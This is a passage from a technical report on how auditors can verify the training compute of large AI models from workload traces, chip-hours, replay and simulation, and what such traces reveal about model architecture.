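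The number of chips can also change. Meta lists configurations with 8,192 and 16,384 chips for the same 16-million-token batch, and each chip does half as much work in the larger configuration. To use a per-chip count, an auditor therefore needs to know how many chips were running at that moment.

Random sampling solves most of this problem. If an auditor picked 100 steps at random from the 1.15 million and averaged their compute, the variation in batch size would leave a standard error of about 2.7 per cent. With the developer's log of batch sizes, sequence lengths and chip counts, the auditor could get a more accurate estimate by sampling each phase separately and checking the log against the traces. Both methods need an accurate count of the total steps, which the auditor cannot verify from a sample.

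### Work the chips did and work the model needed

The 6-FLOP rule gives the arithmetic that training requires in principle, but chips often do more. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines model FLOP as the operations in one forward and one backward pass, however the developer implements them, and hardware FLOP as the operations the chips actually perform.

The main reason for a gap is limited memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing them all can fill a chip's memory. A developer can instead discard them and run the forward pass again when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing everything raises the computation by a third, from 6 FLOP per weight per token to 8. The paper reports that, on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, this made the two passes take 39 per cent longer. It attributes the difference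 from the expected 33 per cent to an optimisation that speeds up the ordinary backward pass.

"Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" proposes recomputing only attention, whose results take a lot of memory to store but little arithmetic to recompute. It reports 2.7 per cent extra arithmetic for GPT-3 and 1.6 per cent for a 530-billion-parameter model. Counting the operators suggests that these are percentages of the forward pass alone. As a share of the forward and backward passes together, the extra arithmetic is about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent.

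A trace includes recomputed work because the chips ran those operators like any others. An auditor can also detect recomputation by counting GEMMs. With full recomputation, the GPT-3 job would have had 16 GEMMs per layer and sequence instead of 12, so its count of 36,960 rules that out. Meta used 8,192-token sequences for the main part of the Llama 3 run and did not recompute activations, so the compute totals with and without recomputed work should nearly agree for that part. For other models, an auditor should report both totals, because a legal threshold might refer to either.

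Restarts also add work, because after a failure the job goes back to its last saved state and repeats the steps since then. Meta's run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, 419 of them unexpectedly. If each stop had led to ten minutes of repeated training, the repeats would have taken up about 6 per cent of the period. Meta does not publish the actual figure, but says that more than 90 per cent of elapsed time went on useful training. The chip-hours would include the repeated steps, but traces of the final sequence of steps would not.

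Discarded runs are harder to find because they don't appear in the final run's trace. The experiments Meta used to choose the size of Llama 3 were small, each using 10^22 FLOP or less, under 0.03 per cent of the main run. A large run abandoned halfway would use far more compute. Whether it belongs in the total depends on how training compute is defined, but the auditor can only consider including it if the developer keeps a list of such runs.

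### Checking against chip-hours

Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's peak rate and by utilisation gives the hardware estimate, a second total for Llama 3. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's figures, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format that Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Meta reports utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, which gives between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

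That is 10 to 24 per cent more than the published total. Lost time explains part of the difference. Assuming 41 per cent utilisation for 90 per cent of the hours gives 4.05 × 10^25, which is 7 per cent above the 3.78 × 10^25 of matrix work. Attention and the long-context stage could account for the remaining 7 per cent. But the published chip-hours have no breakdown, so they might also include fine-tuning after the main run. Meta has not published enough information to tell these explanations apart.

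A ten per cent gap on the Llama run is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. *UberWeb* estimates that training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 36 trillion tokens took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so that much compute could cover two such runs.

The two estimates are also less independent than they look. NVIDIA calculates utilisation by dividing a model's FLOP by the step time, the number of chips and their peak rate. If the developer supplies a utilisation figure calculated this way and the auditor multiplies it by those same three numbers, the result is just the developer's original FLOP count, whether or not it was right. To check that count, the auditor needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' performance counters, or at least a plausible range from similar jobs.

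Low-precision arithmetic can make the hardware estimate wrong by a factor of two. A GEMM of a given shape takes the same number of FLOP in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but the H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit peak. An auditor who assumed 16-bit arithmetic for an 8-bit run, and applied the correct 8-bit utilisation, would get half the true total. The data types in a trace let the auditor avoid this mistake and, when a run mixes formats, work out how much of the arithmetic used each one.

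### Reinforcement learning

These calculations assume that the model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers uses much of the compute.

Generating a token takes only a forward pass, at about 2 FLOP per weight, while training on it takes 6. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. The share grows when the developer discards some of the answers. After pre-training Llama 3, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best. If all the answers are the same length and the developer trains once on the chosen one, generation takes 77 per cent of the arithmetic with 10 answers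 and 91 per cent with 30, not counting the reward model.

These shares are calculated. We found no 2025 or 2026 figures from a frontier developer that split a reinforcement-learning run's FLOP between generating text and updating weights.

Generation takes up a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic. The model generates one token at a time, so S in the *LIMINAL* formulas is 1, and each weight matrix multiplies only one row per sequence. The chip therefore spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. If generation is a quarter of the arithmetic and runs at 10 per cent utilisation, while the updates run at 40 per cent, generation takes 57 per cent of the chip time and average utilisation falls to 23 per cent. An auditor who applied 40 per cent to all the chip-hours would overestimate the compute by about 75 per cent.

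Generation usually runs on separate software, called an inference engine, so a trace of the training program misses it. Sridharan and colleagues say they are still adding Chakra collection to one such engine, vLLM, through its built-in profiler, and they have tested it on fewer chips than they used for their training traces. An auditor of a reinforcement-learning run would need traces from both programs and a way to match them up.

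Compute for sampling is also harder to calculate. Attention takes more compute with each token the model adds to an answer, and answers vary in length, so an auditor can't multiply the compute for one typical step by the number of steps. Shared prompts complicate the count further. When Meta's model wrote several answers to one prompt, the software kept the processed prompt in memory and reused it for all of them, so counting the full prompt for each answer would include work the chips never did.

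An auditor may not recognise the generation as part of training, because it has no backward pass and its trace looks like that of a finished model answering customers. A developer may also use the same engine for both. The auditor can still calculate a minimum from the training traces. Generating the tokens used in the updates took at least a third as much arithmetic as training on them, if the model that generated them was the same size. The actual amount may be higher, because answers that the developer discarded don't appear in the training traces.

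## What does a trace show about communication, and can replay or simulation confirm it?

An auditor can use the communication records in a trace to work out how the developer split the job and how much traffic the split created. Replay tests the trace by running the recorded operations on real chips, and simulation tests it by calculating how long they should take.

### Reading the layout

Every way of splitting a job produces its own pattern of messages.

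| Pattern in the trace | Likely split | What the ranks exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Several AllReduces per layer in a small group | Tensor | Activations and their gradients |
| Several AllGathers and ReduceScatters per layer in a small group | Tensor, with sequence parallelism | Activations and their gradients |
| Point-to-point messages between neighbouring stages | Pipeline | Activations forwards, gradients backwards |
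| AllReduce, or ReduceScatter and AllGather, near the end of a step | Data | Gradients, sometimes updated weights |
| AllGather before each layer, ReduceScatter after it in the backward pass | Fully sharded data | Weights and gradients |
| AllToAlls in each mixture-of-experts layer | Expert | Data for individual tokens |

Sequence parallelism extends tensor parallelism by also dividing the text sequence among the chips. In fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a share of the weights and collects the rest layer by layer.

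Sridharan and colleagues traced a GPT-3 model with 5 billion parameters on eight chips in three layouts. Each chip performed these operations:

| Layout | Point-to-point | AllReduce | AllGather | ReduceScatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, with sequence parallelism | 0 | 514 | 18,816 | 12,416 |
| Pipeline | 136 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully sharded data | 0 | 17 | 784 | 400 |

The three layouts are easy to tell apart, and the large counts are consistent with a model of 24 layers and a step of 128 sequences. With sequence parallelism, each layer needs two AllGathers and two ReduceScatters in the forward pass, the same in the backward pass, and two more AllGathers to recover inputs that the chips did not keep. Six AllGathers × 24 layers × 128 sequences is 18,432, and three more per sequence outside the layers bring the total to 18,816.

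This kind of counting can also expose a wrong label. The same table lists one job as Llama 3 70B on eight chips, with 49,536 GEMMs and 16,897 AllReduces. Both counts fit a 32-layer model with 128 sequences per step. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and no whole number of sequences produces that GEMM count with 80 layers. The researchers may have shortened the model to fit it on eight chips, but an auditor would want an explanation.

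Process groups also identify which ranks communicate with each other. Suppose the developer of the 43-billion-parameter job described earlier numbered the ranks so that neighbours share a tensor group. Rank 0 would then exchange activations with ranks 1, 2 and 3 inside every layer, pass its stage's results to rank 8, and combine gradients with rank 4.

AllGathers and ReduceScatters occur in three rows of the first table, so the type of operation does not always identify the layout, but its dependencies can help. An AllGather of activations has to wait for the previous layer's results. Yoo, Man and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flint* that an AllGather of weights in fully sharded training needs no earlier result, although PyTorch's original implementation makes it wait anyway to save memory. In a trace, the AllGather of activations would have a data dependency on the previous layer, while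 the AllGather of weights would have only a synchronisation dependency. An auditor can use this difference only if the developer leaves the two kinds of dependency labelled.

Expert parallelism can look like pipeline parallelism in a trace. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations, breaks each AllToAll into separate sends and receives, and according to Man and colleagues, Kineto records the volume only for those sends and receives. One of their traces, from a mixture-of-experts model trained on eight chips with expert parallelism alone, contains about 45,000 MB of sends per chip. An auditor who assumed every send was pipeline traffic would wrongly infer that the run used pipeline parallelism.

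Message sizes can also help distinguish types of parallelism, although they reveal some of the model's dimensions. *SimAI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism typically involve messages of tens to hundreds of megabytes, regardless of cluster size. Data parallelism often involves gigabytes per operation, across hundreds or thousands of servers.

### From message size to traffic

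The size of a message is usually not the amount of traffic it causes. In a ring AllReduce, N ranks form a circle and cut the message into N equal pieces. For N − 1 rounds, each rank passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. Every rank then holds one finished piece of the sum, and another N − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces round the circle. Therefore:

traffic sent per rank = 2(N − 1)/N × message size

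For the 128 MB AllReduce over eight ranks in the Chakra sample trace, each piece is 16 MB and there are 14 rounds, so each rank sends 224 MB and the group sends 1,792 MB. An AllGather or a ReduceScatter is half of this procedure, so each rank would send 112 MB for a full tensor of 128 MB.

The formula assumes a ring, but a Chakra trace normally does not record which algorithm the chips used. *Towards a Standardized Representation for Deep Learning Collective Algorithms* (Yoo, Won and colleagues, 2024) explains that a collective node indicates only that the operation took place, and each simulator fills in its own algorithm. In a simple binary tree, for example, the chips pass their sums up to a root, which sends the result back down. A chip at the bottom sends 128 MB, while one with a parent and two children sends 384 MB. The total is still 1,792 MB, the same as for the ring, because each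 of the seven links carries the message once in each direction. An auditor comparing a trace with byte counts from the network can therefore rely more on the total for a group than on the figure for one chip. Even the total would be lower if the network's switches did the additions.

How long an operation takes depends on the network as well as the traffic. Sridharan and colleagues traced the training of Mixtral 8×22B on 32 H200 chips over InfiniBand, a fast network between servers, at 400 and 100 gigabits per second. Both runs used the same layout, with tensor groups of four and expert groups of eight. Tensor parallelism ran mainly inside the servers, while most of the expert traffic crossed the network. At the lower bandwidth, the AllToAlls took about 4.1 times as long and the AllGathers about 4.4 times as long. Of the other two collectives, ReduceScatter and AllReduce, one took 1.5 times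 as long and the other 9.7 times.

The paper argues that the slowdown should be less than fourfold because the two networks also differ in latency, the fixed delay before data arrives, but three of the four slowdowns it reports are more than fourfold. The two networks also seem to belong to different clusters, at Georgia Tech and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, so bandwidth may not be the only difference. An auditor could still use such timings as a coarse test of the declared hardware. AllToAlls that take four times as long as they should on the declared network need an explanation, but a gap of 10 or 20 per cent is much weaker evidence.

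Congestion is one reason to allow a wide margin. In another experiment, the Chakra group used an emulator to send traffic from a synthetic trace through real 400-gigabit switches. AllReduces and AllToAlls each ran steadily on their own. When the two alternated, AllReduce speed varied widely, and some parts of the AllToAlls arrived late enough to delay the whole job.

### What a network operator already sees

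Much of the layout can be recovered without a workload trace. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does this using records from the network switches of a large training platform. The switches record each data flow's start time, source, destination, size and duration, and LLMPrism does not use the contents. The researchers wanted to diagnose slow jobs on a platform whose customers keep their layouts private.

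LLMPrism first sorts the chips into jobs. It groups chips that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. From one minute of traffic among 2,880 chips, it identified 19 jobs, which the researchers verified with the jobs' owners.

LLMPrism then classifies each pair of chips that communicate. It uses the longer pauses between flows to separate training steps. It labels a pair as pipeline parallel if all the flows between the two chips within a step have the same size, and as data parallel if the sizes vary. A final pass corrects mistakes using the rule that if chip A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must be in the same data-parallel group.

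Jiang and colleagues tested this on five jobs of 1,024 chips each, whose real layouts they knew. One minute of traffic was enough to classify every pair correctly. Without the final pass, accuracy was 96 per cent after one minute and 99.6 per cent after ten. LLMPrism also reconstructs when each chip was communicating, and on a 1,024-chip job its timeline was within 0.3 per cent of the one from PyTorch's profiler.

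The switches carry only traffic between servers, so tensor parallelism inside a server stays hidden. LLMPrism sorts pairs into two types, and the paper does not cover expert parallelism, whose AllToAlls would add a third. Computation appears only as gaps between messages, which could contain any kind of work. The test jobs came from internal users who had no reason to disguise their traffic, so the perfect score may not hold for a developer that wants to mislead auditors.

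A developer that rents its chips hides little from the cloud provider by removing process groups from a trace, though it may still want to hide them from an outside auditor. An auditor with access to the provider's flow records could check whether the traced messages between servers add up to the recorded traffic. Collecting those records hardly affects the job, whereas Jiang and colleagues cite a 5 per cent slowdown for XPUTimer, a tool that records training jobs from the inside.

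### Replaying a trace

Chakra's replay tool starts one process per rank, and each process loads that rank's trace. The user can run everything, only the computation, only the communication, or a selected range of operations. The tool sets up the operators through PyTorch, reserves memory for their tensors, and fills the tensors with random data where it can. It then runs the operators in their recorded order and measures how long each one takes. Replay needs only the host trace, because the hardware supplies new timings.

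Sridharan and colleagues replayed the communication of the 43-billion-parameter job on 32 H100 chips. They list ten of the largest operations, all in groups of two ranks, which in this layout are the data-parallel pairs. Nine had 1 to 29 per cent higher bandwidth than in the original run, and one was 22 per cent slower. They attribute the higher speeds to the missing computation, which competes with communication for memory in a real run. Replaying only the communication therefore tends to give a minimum for how long the communication should have taken.

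The sizes of these messages also fit the declared job. The largest ReduceScatters moved 9.0 GB of 32-bit numbers, or about 2.25 billion values. The largest AllGathers moved 4.5 GB, which is the same number of values if they used 16-bit numbers. Each chip in this layout holds roughly a sixteenth of the 43 billion weights, or 2.7 billion, so the messages are about the right size for its gradients and weights.

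Some of the published timings are harder to reconcile with the listed bandwidths. The table lists 153.9 GB per second for a 404 MB ReduceScatter, but moving that much data in the reported 22.4 milliseconds works out to about 18 GB per second. The duration may include time that one rank spent waiting for the other. An auditor would need to know how the developer measured both duration and bandwidth before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

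Replay of whole production jobs goes back at least to *Mystique* (2023), a system its developers tested at Meta. Mystique recorded a single training step, using about ten extra lines of code, and turned the trace into a PyTorch program with every operator, argument and dependency fixed in advance. Sridharan and colleagues cite it as evidence that replay can closely match full production workloads, but they give no percentage. Mystique supported PyTorch's basic operators and a large fraction, but not all, of the custom operators in Meta's production models. An auditor's replay could have similar gaps if a frontier developer used its own kernels and didn't supply the code for them.

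A complete replay also needs as many chips as the original job. For a frontier run, the auditor would probably have to borrow the developer's cluster for a few steps. The auditor could instead replay one rank's computation on one chip of the declared type, which would test the timings of the GEMMs but not of the messages. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026) presents a third option, PrismLLM, which replays execution graphs on a small number of GPUs to imitate a much larger job.

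### Simulating a trace

ASTRA-sim takes a Chakra trace and a description of the machine. Its workload layer reads the operations and their dependencies, its system layer schedules them and breaks collectives into individual transfers, and its network layer calculates how long the transfers take. According to *ASTRA-sim2.0* (2023), computation times come either from a separate model of the chip or from real measurements. An auditor should not take these times from the developer's trace, because the simulation would then test only the communication and the order of operations.

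*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) compared ASTRA-sim with one measured AllToAll of 2 GB messages on 32 accelerators. The simulated time was 107.8 milliseconds and the real time was 102.7, an error of 4.9 per cent. Man and colleagues tested whole training jobs on up to 128 GPUs, using ASTRA-sim for the communication and scheduling and their own estimates for the computation. Their average error in running time was 3.5 per cent. However, communication did not overlap with computation in many of the real traces, so they turned overlap off in the simulator for those jobs. That is reasonable when designing hardware, but an auditor who adjusts a simulation to fit a trace makes it a weaker test of that trace.

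*ASTRA-sim 3.0* (Won, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier versions of the simulator offered only a few textbook algorithms for collectives, modeled a transfer between two GPUs as a single event, and did not model competition between kernels for the same GPU. The new version models transfers in pieces of about 128 bytes and accepts custom algorithms.

SimAI, a simulator from Alibaba Cloud, starts from a description of the model, the software settings and the network instead of a trace. It runs the real training software on one server as if that server were part of a large cluster, but skips the communication. It combines measured times for GPU kernels with a packet-by-packet simulation of the network. Wang and colleagues report an average deviation of 1.9 per cent from real results, and they checked the dependencies between operations on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. An auditor could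 use SimAI to predict the step time from the declared configuration and compare it with the step time in the trace.

Lumos, a tool for estimating the performance of large training jobs, models the order of work within and between GPU streams. Sridharan and colleagues include the same kinds of dependency in Chakra traces. Without these dependencies, a simulator might run two operations at once when one had to wait for the other in the real program.

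Simulating a training run requires fewer chips than running it, but can take much longer. Wang and colleagues found that simulating one step of GPT-3 on 128 GPUs with PyTorch traces and ASTRA-sim could take a day, while the real hardware took two seconds.

There is little evidence of how accurate simulators are at frontier scale. *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (2025) notes that testing them on thousands of nodes is usually infeasible. Most developers compare their results with published ones, or test on a few machines and assume that the accuracy carries over. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) presents a simulator with an average error of 9.9 per cent when checked against published running times for GPT models on clusters of 64 to 3,072 GPUs. The largest of those clusters had less than a fifth of the 16,384 GPUs that Meta used for Llama 3.

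### Generating the expected trace

Replay and simulation both start from what the developer has declared. The auditor could also generate the expected trace with STAGE or Flint and compare it with the submitted one. This use is an inference, since neither tool's paper proposes it. But both papers test their tools by comparing generated traces with real ones, much as an auditor would.

STAGE needs a description of the model and the parallelism layout to build its graph. It represents each tensor's dimensions with symbols and marks how the chips divide the tensor. When an operator leaves each chip with a partial sum, STAGE inserts an AllReduce if the next operator needs the full result on every chip, or a ReduceScatter if each chip needs only its own slice. Once the graph is complete, STAGE replaces the symbols with the real sizes. Man and colleagues report that STAGE can generate training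 traces for 32,000 GPUs in under 30 minutes.

The STAGE paper compares the tool's output with real traces from jobs on up to 128 GPUs. Estimated peak memory was about 97 per cent of the measured figure, excluding the memory that the GPU software takes up at the start. Estimated computing times were off by 0.3 to 15 per cent. The paper gives the average error as 4.25 per cent, although the twelve errors in its table average 6.6 per cent. For most jobs, the estimated and measured times for attention are identical, because STAGE looks up measured times where they exist. An auditor would have to get those measurements from a source other than the developer.

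The communication errors also vary more between types of operation than the totals suggest. The paper lists a total error below 3 per cent for every job, including 2.98 per cent for the Llama job on 16 GPUs. In that job, however, the generated trace contained 164,257 MB of AllReduce messages per GPU and the real trace contained 139,553 MB, a difference of 18 per cent. An auditor should therefore compare each type of operation separately.

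Flint starts from the model's PyTorch code. It launches one CPU process for each GPU in a simulated cluster and gives these processes tensors that have a shape but no contents. PyTorch's compiler then traces the code as if the GPUs existed. Measurements on one real GPU can supply the durations of the compute operations.

Yoo and colleagues found that Flint's counts of GEMMs, attention operations and collectives largely matched those in real traces from H100 chips. The counts of minor operations differed more, partly because the hardware can carry out one PyTorch operation as two kernels. They also compared running times for two configurations on a single eight-chip server and describe the results as well aligned. Flint captures the graph before the compiler's final optimisations, so an auditor would have to apply the same optimisations as the developer. Custom functions and code whose path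 depends on the data can leave gaps in the graph.

The design of that running-time test would suit an audit. The researchers measured the real run, then simulated both the recorded trace and the generated one in ASTRA-sim. A gap between the two simulations points to a difference in the recorded work, while a gap between the real run and the simulation of its own trace points to an error in the simulator. An auditor who compared only the generated trace's simulated running time with the declared one could not tell which of these had caused a gap.

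Either tool would require the developer to disclose more than the trace: the architecture for STAGE, and the source code for Flint.

### How far to trust a match

A successful replay or simulation is evidence that the declared operations could run in the declared time on the declared hardware. Either method would catch some careless falsehoods, such as a GEMM reported to finish faster than the chip's peak rate allows, or a tensor-parallel layout without the messages it needs. Either could also reveal inflated durations, which a developer might use to account for chip time spent on something else.

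The accuracy of the tool limits how much inflation an auditor could detect. A run on 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If the auditor has to accept a 3.5 per cent discrepancy, the average error in the STAGE tests, the developer could hide about 250,000 chip-hours, or 350 chips running all month. With RAPID-LLM's average error of 9.9 per cent, the figure would be over 700,000 chip-hours. Repeating the simulation would not help much if the simulator made the same error each time. Replay on the declared hardware avoids errors in modelling the chip, but its timings still vary with congestion and with how much of the job the auditor runs.

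Total times can also match because errors cancel out. In tests on Mixtral 8×7B with 32 GPUs, STAGE overestimated the time for matrix multiplications (GEMMs) by 17 per cent and underestimated the time for miscellaneous operations by 27 per cent. Comparing operators one by one would make it harder for a developer to offset one false entry with another.

These tests also do not rule out a generated trace of a run that never took place. The developer could run a few steps to get realistic durations, and the trace would then replay correctly and match the one the auditor generates. To detect the substitution, the auditor would need evidence that the developer did not produce, such as the cloud provider's network traffic records for the period of the declared run.

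## What can be worked out about the model from a trace that holds no weights?

An auditor needs a description of the model to generate an expected trace, and the developer may refuse to describe it. But the developer's own trace may already contain most of that description. The 2023 paper by Sridharan and colleagues is inconsistent on this point. It says that traces hide model details but also warns that a recipient could reconstruct the model. The 2026 paper by Sridharan and colleagues repeats the assurance but not the warning.

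A trace that holds no weights can still reveal the model's architecture. Someone with a detailed trace could write a program that builds the same layers in the same sizes and fills them with random numbers. *Mystique* already does something close to this for replay. An assurance that a trace does not reveal "the model" can therefore be true of the trained weights but not of the architecture. The promise in MLCommons' *Chakra comes of age* (2026) is easier to defend because it covers only weights, datasets and source code. MLCommons' original announcement of Chakra had already listed architecture among the things that companies find difficult to share.

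The assurance could be true of a trace that contains very little. A compute node can consist of little more than a duration, and a file of durations and message sizes reveals much less than one that includes every shape. Pre-execution traces are at the other extreme and "closely resemble the model itself", according to the 2026 paper. A trace with shapes contains the same kind of numbers as the spreadsheets that cloud companies used to share only under non-disclosure agreements, so it would be odd to treat it as less sensitive.

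### Widths from shapes

We made the calculations in this section and the next two by applying simple arithmetic to published figures. Attacks trained on examples can work from less information.

Suppose one chip's trace shows a multiplication by a 4,096 × 1,792 matrix, then one by a 1,792 × 4,096 matrix, then an AllReduce over eight ranks. This sequence is the feed-forward part of a layer under tensor parallelism. Every chip receives the whole input, so 4,096 is the full width of the model. Each chip holds only an eighth of the first matrix's columns, so the full feed-forward width is 8 × 1,792 = 14,336.

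An auditor can also estimate the number of attention heads in a layer by multiplying the number on one chip by the number of chips that share the layer. If each of eight chips has four query heads and one key/value head, the whole layer has 32 query heads and 8 key/value heads. In a larger group, this method can overcount the key/value heads. Eight key/value heads are too few for sixteen chips to each have a different one, so the software has to copy or split them, and an auditor who multiplied one head by sixteen would get twice the true number.

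Combining matrices can cause a similar mistake. The feed-forward part of a Llama model has two input matrices of equal size, and some software combines them into one. The chip's first matrix would then be 4,096 × 3,584, and multiplying 3,584 by eight would give 28,672, the feed-forward width of Llama 3 70B. An auditor can catch the error from the next multiplication, because its input is still 1,792 wide.

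*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the dimensions in this example for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but they are not enough to identify it. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) lists the same width, feed-forward width and number of layers (32) for Mixtral 8×7B. The auditor could tell the two apart by looking for Mixtral's router and its eight experts per layer.

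Mixture-of-experts models have more distinctive shapes. *Redundancy Meets Synergy* (2026) gives DeepSeekMoE 16B a width of 2,048, a feed-forward width of 10,944 in the first layer, experts 1,408 wide in the other 27 layers, and a vocabulary of 102,400 tokens. These dimensions would appear in the shapes of its matrices, although software sometimes pads the vocabulary to a convenient size. The router is a small matrix with one column for each of the 64 experts it can choose, so its shape reveals how many there are. It sends each token to six of them, so their inputs have about six rows in total for every token. An auditor could divide the total number of rows by the number of tokens to get the number of routed experts used per token, provided that the software had not padded or dropped many tokens.

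### Layers from counts

The earlier check of GPT-3's operation counts started from a known number of layers. It also works in reverse, so an auditor can sometimes calculate the number of layers from the counts, even without shapes. For a GPT-style model that does not recompute its GEMMs:

attention operations = 2 × layers × sequences

GEMMs = 12 × layers × sequences + 3 × sequences

The GEMM count equals 12 × layers × sequences plus 3 × sequences, where the last term is the final output multiplication. The attention count equals 2 × layers × sequences, so subtracting six times the attention count from the GEMM count leaves three times the number of sequences. Once the auditor knows the number of sequences, they can calculate the number of layers from either equation.

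| Label in the Chakra paper | GEMMs | Attention operations | Sequences | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 5B, 8 chips | 37,248 | 6,144 | 128 | 24 |
| GPT-3 175B, 32 chips | 36,960 | 6,144 | 32 | 96 |
| Llama 3 70B, 8 chips | 49,536 | 8,192 | 128 | 32 |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, confirms that the 175-billion-parameter model has 96 layers. The paper includes no 5-billion-parameter model to compare with the first row. The two GPT-3 jobs have the same number of attention operations, although one model has four times as many layers as the other. An auditor with only that count could not tell the two jobs apart.

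The method also depends on which chip the trace comes from. Under pipeline parallelism, only the last stage computes the final output. When the Chakra group split the 5-billion-parameter model into eight stages, the chip in its table performed 4,608 GEMMs and 768 attention operations. That is exactly six GEMMs per attention operation, so the subtraction leaves no GEMMs from which to infer the number of sequences. An auditor would need a trace from the last stage, or the number of sequences from another source.

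The Llama row is the job whose label did not match its counts in the earlier check. Two more jobs under the same name have the same problem. Each has two pipeline stages, and their attention counts, 4,096 and 2,048, are not multiples of 40, the number of layers each stage should have. All three jobs fit a 32-layer model.

The harmless explanation, that the researchers shortened the model, is plausible because others also change the depth of known designs. *HAPMoE* (2026), a paper on planning parallelism layouts, tests two "Mixtral-style" models that match the widths of Mixtral 8×7B and 8×22B but have 24 and 48 layers instead of 32 and 56. The shapes in the Llama traces would help settle the question. A width of 8,192 would indicate a shortened 70-billion-parameter model, while 4,096 would suggest that someone traced Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and mislabeled it.

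Mixture-of-experts models need a different calculation, because some layers may not have experts. The Chakra paper lists 896 attention operations per chip for both DeepSeekMoE and Mixtral 8×22B. That number is divisible by 28, the layer count reported in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), and by 56, the layer count in a copy of Mixtral 8×22B's configuration file on Hugging Face. It is also divisible by 32 and 64, so divisibility alone is weak evidence of a model's layer count.

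For DeepSeekMoE, the AllToAlls provide a better test. Each layer with experts needs two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so dividing the 1,728 AllToAlls by four gives 432, the number of layers with experts multiplied by the number of sequences. Dividing the 896 attention operations by two gives 448, the total number of layers multiplied by the number of sequences. The ratio of 432 to 448 is 27 to 28, as expected, because the developers put experts in every layer except the first.

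A 56-layer model with two ordinary layers would have the same ratio, with 8 sequences instead of 16, but the GEMM count rules it out. With 16 sequences, the chip's 27,456 GEMMs come to 1,716 per sequence:

| Part of the model | GEMMs per sequence |
|---|---|
| Attention matrices in 28 layers | 168 |
| Feed-forward part of the first layer | 6 |
| Final output | 3 |
| Routers in 27 layers | 81 |
| Experts in 27 layers | 1,458 |

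Each expert accounts for six GEMMs, so each layer with experts has 1,458 / (27 × 6) = 9 expert blocks on the chip. Eight are the chip's share of the 64 routed experts. The ninth is evidently the two shared experts, combined into one block, which processes every token. The same calculation for 56 layers and 8 sequences does not give a whole number.

This pattern can distinguish some well-known models. *Beyond Task-Agnostic* (2026) lists Moonlight 16B, which has the same number of experts as DeepSeekMoE, as having 27 layers, 26 of which have experts. Qwen1.5-MoE has experts in all 24 layers. *MergeMix* (2026) describes a 20-layer experimental model in which, again, only the first layer has no experts. An auditor who found a ratio of 19 to 20 could reasonably guess, but not be sure, that the model has 20 layers.

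The Mixtral 8×22B counts are harder to explain. The paper gives a global batch of 32 sequences for a job with this layout, or four for each of the eight data-parallel copies. The 896 AllToAlls fit this exactly, at four per layer per sequence across 56 layers. But the 896 attention operations also work out to four, instead of the expected two. Perhaps the software split each one into two kernels. An auditor who assumed two attention operations per layer per sequence would conclude that the chip had processed eight sequences instead of four.

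### A width from one message

Message sizes can reveal a model's width even without any record of its computation. For example, the replay of the 43-billion-parameter GPT job includes a 9.0G ReduceScatter of 32-bit numbers. The Chakra paper states that the model has 48 layers but does not give its width. If G means 2^30 bytes, the message can hold 2,415,919,104 gradients. Each copy of the model is spread across 16 chips, so the layers have about 38.7 billion weights, or 805,306,368 per layer.

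A standard GPT layer of width d has 12d² weights, with 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward part. A layer with 805,306,368 weights therefore has a width of exactly 8,192. *Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models* (2023) describes a proprietary 43-billion-parameter GPT model from NVIDIA's Nemo family with 48 layers and the same width. The model in the trace almost certainly has the same design.

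The exact match is partly luck, because the paper rounds the message size. A reported 9.0G could be anything from 8.95G to 9.05G, which allows widths from about 8,170 to 8,215. But developers usually choose widths that are round numbers in binary. In OpenAI's GPT-3 table, seven of the eight widths are multiples of 128, and 8,192 is the only multiple of 128 in that range. The same habit makes it unlikely that G means a billion bytes, since the width would then be about 7,906.

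The result also depends on the type of layer. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) gives the formula for a Llama-style layer, whose feed-forward part has three matrices instead of two: 4d² + 3 × d × feed-forward width. Under this formula, the same message would imply a model width of about 7,094 if the feed-forward width were four times the model width, or about 7,452 if it were 3.5 times, as in Llama 3 8B. Neither is a multiple of 128, which makes a standard GPT layer more likely. However, a Llama-style layer with a ratio of 8/3 also has 12d² weights, so an auditor could not tell it from a GPT layer using this message.

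The calculation also assumes that the message carried the gradients of all the layers on a chip and nothing else. This excludes the input and output tables for the vocabulary, which would be correct for a middle pipeline stage. Those tables should account for most of the difference between 38.7 billion and 43 billion. If the model has two separate tables of width 8,192, its vocabulary is roughly 235,000 to 296,000 tokens. The range is wide because "43 billion" is rounded.

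### What is recoverable

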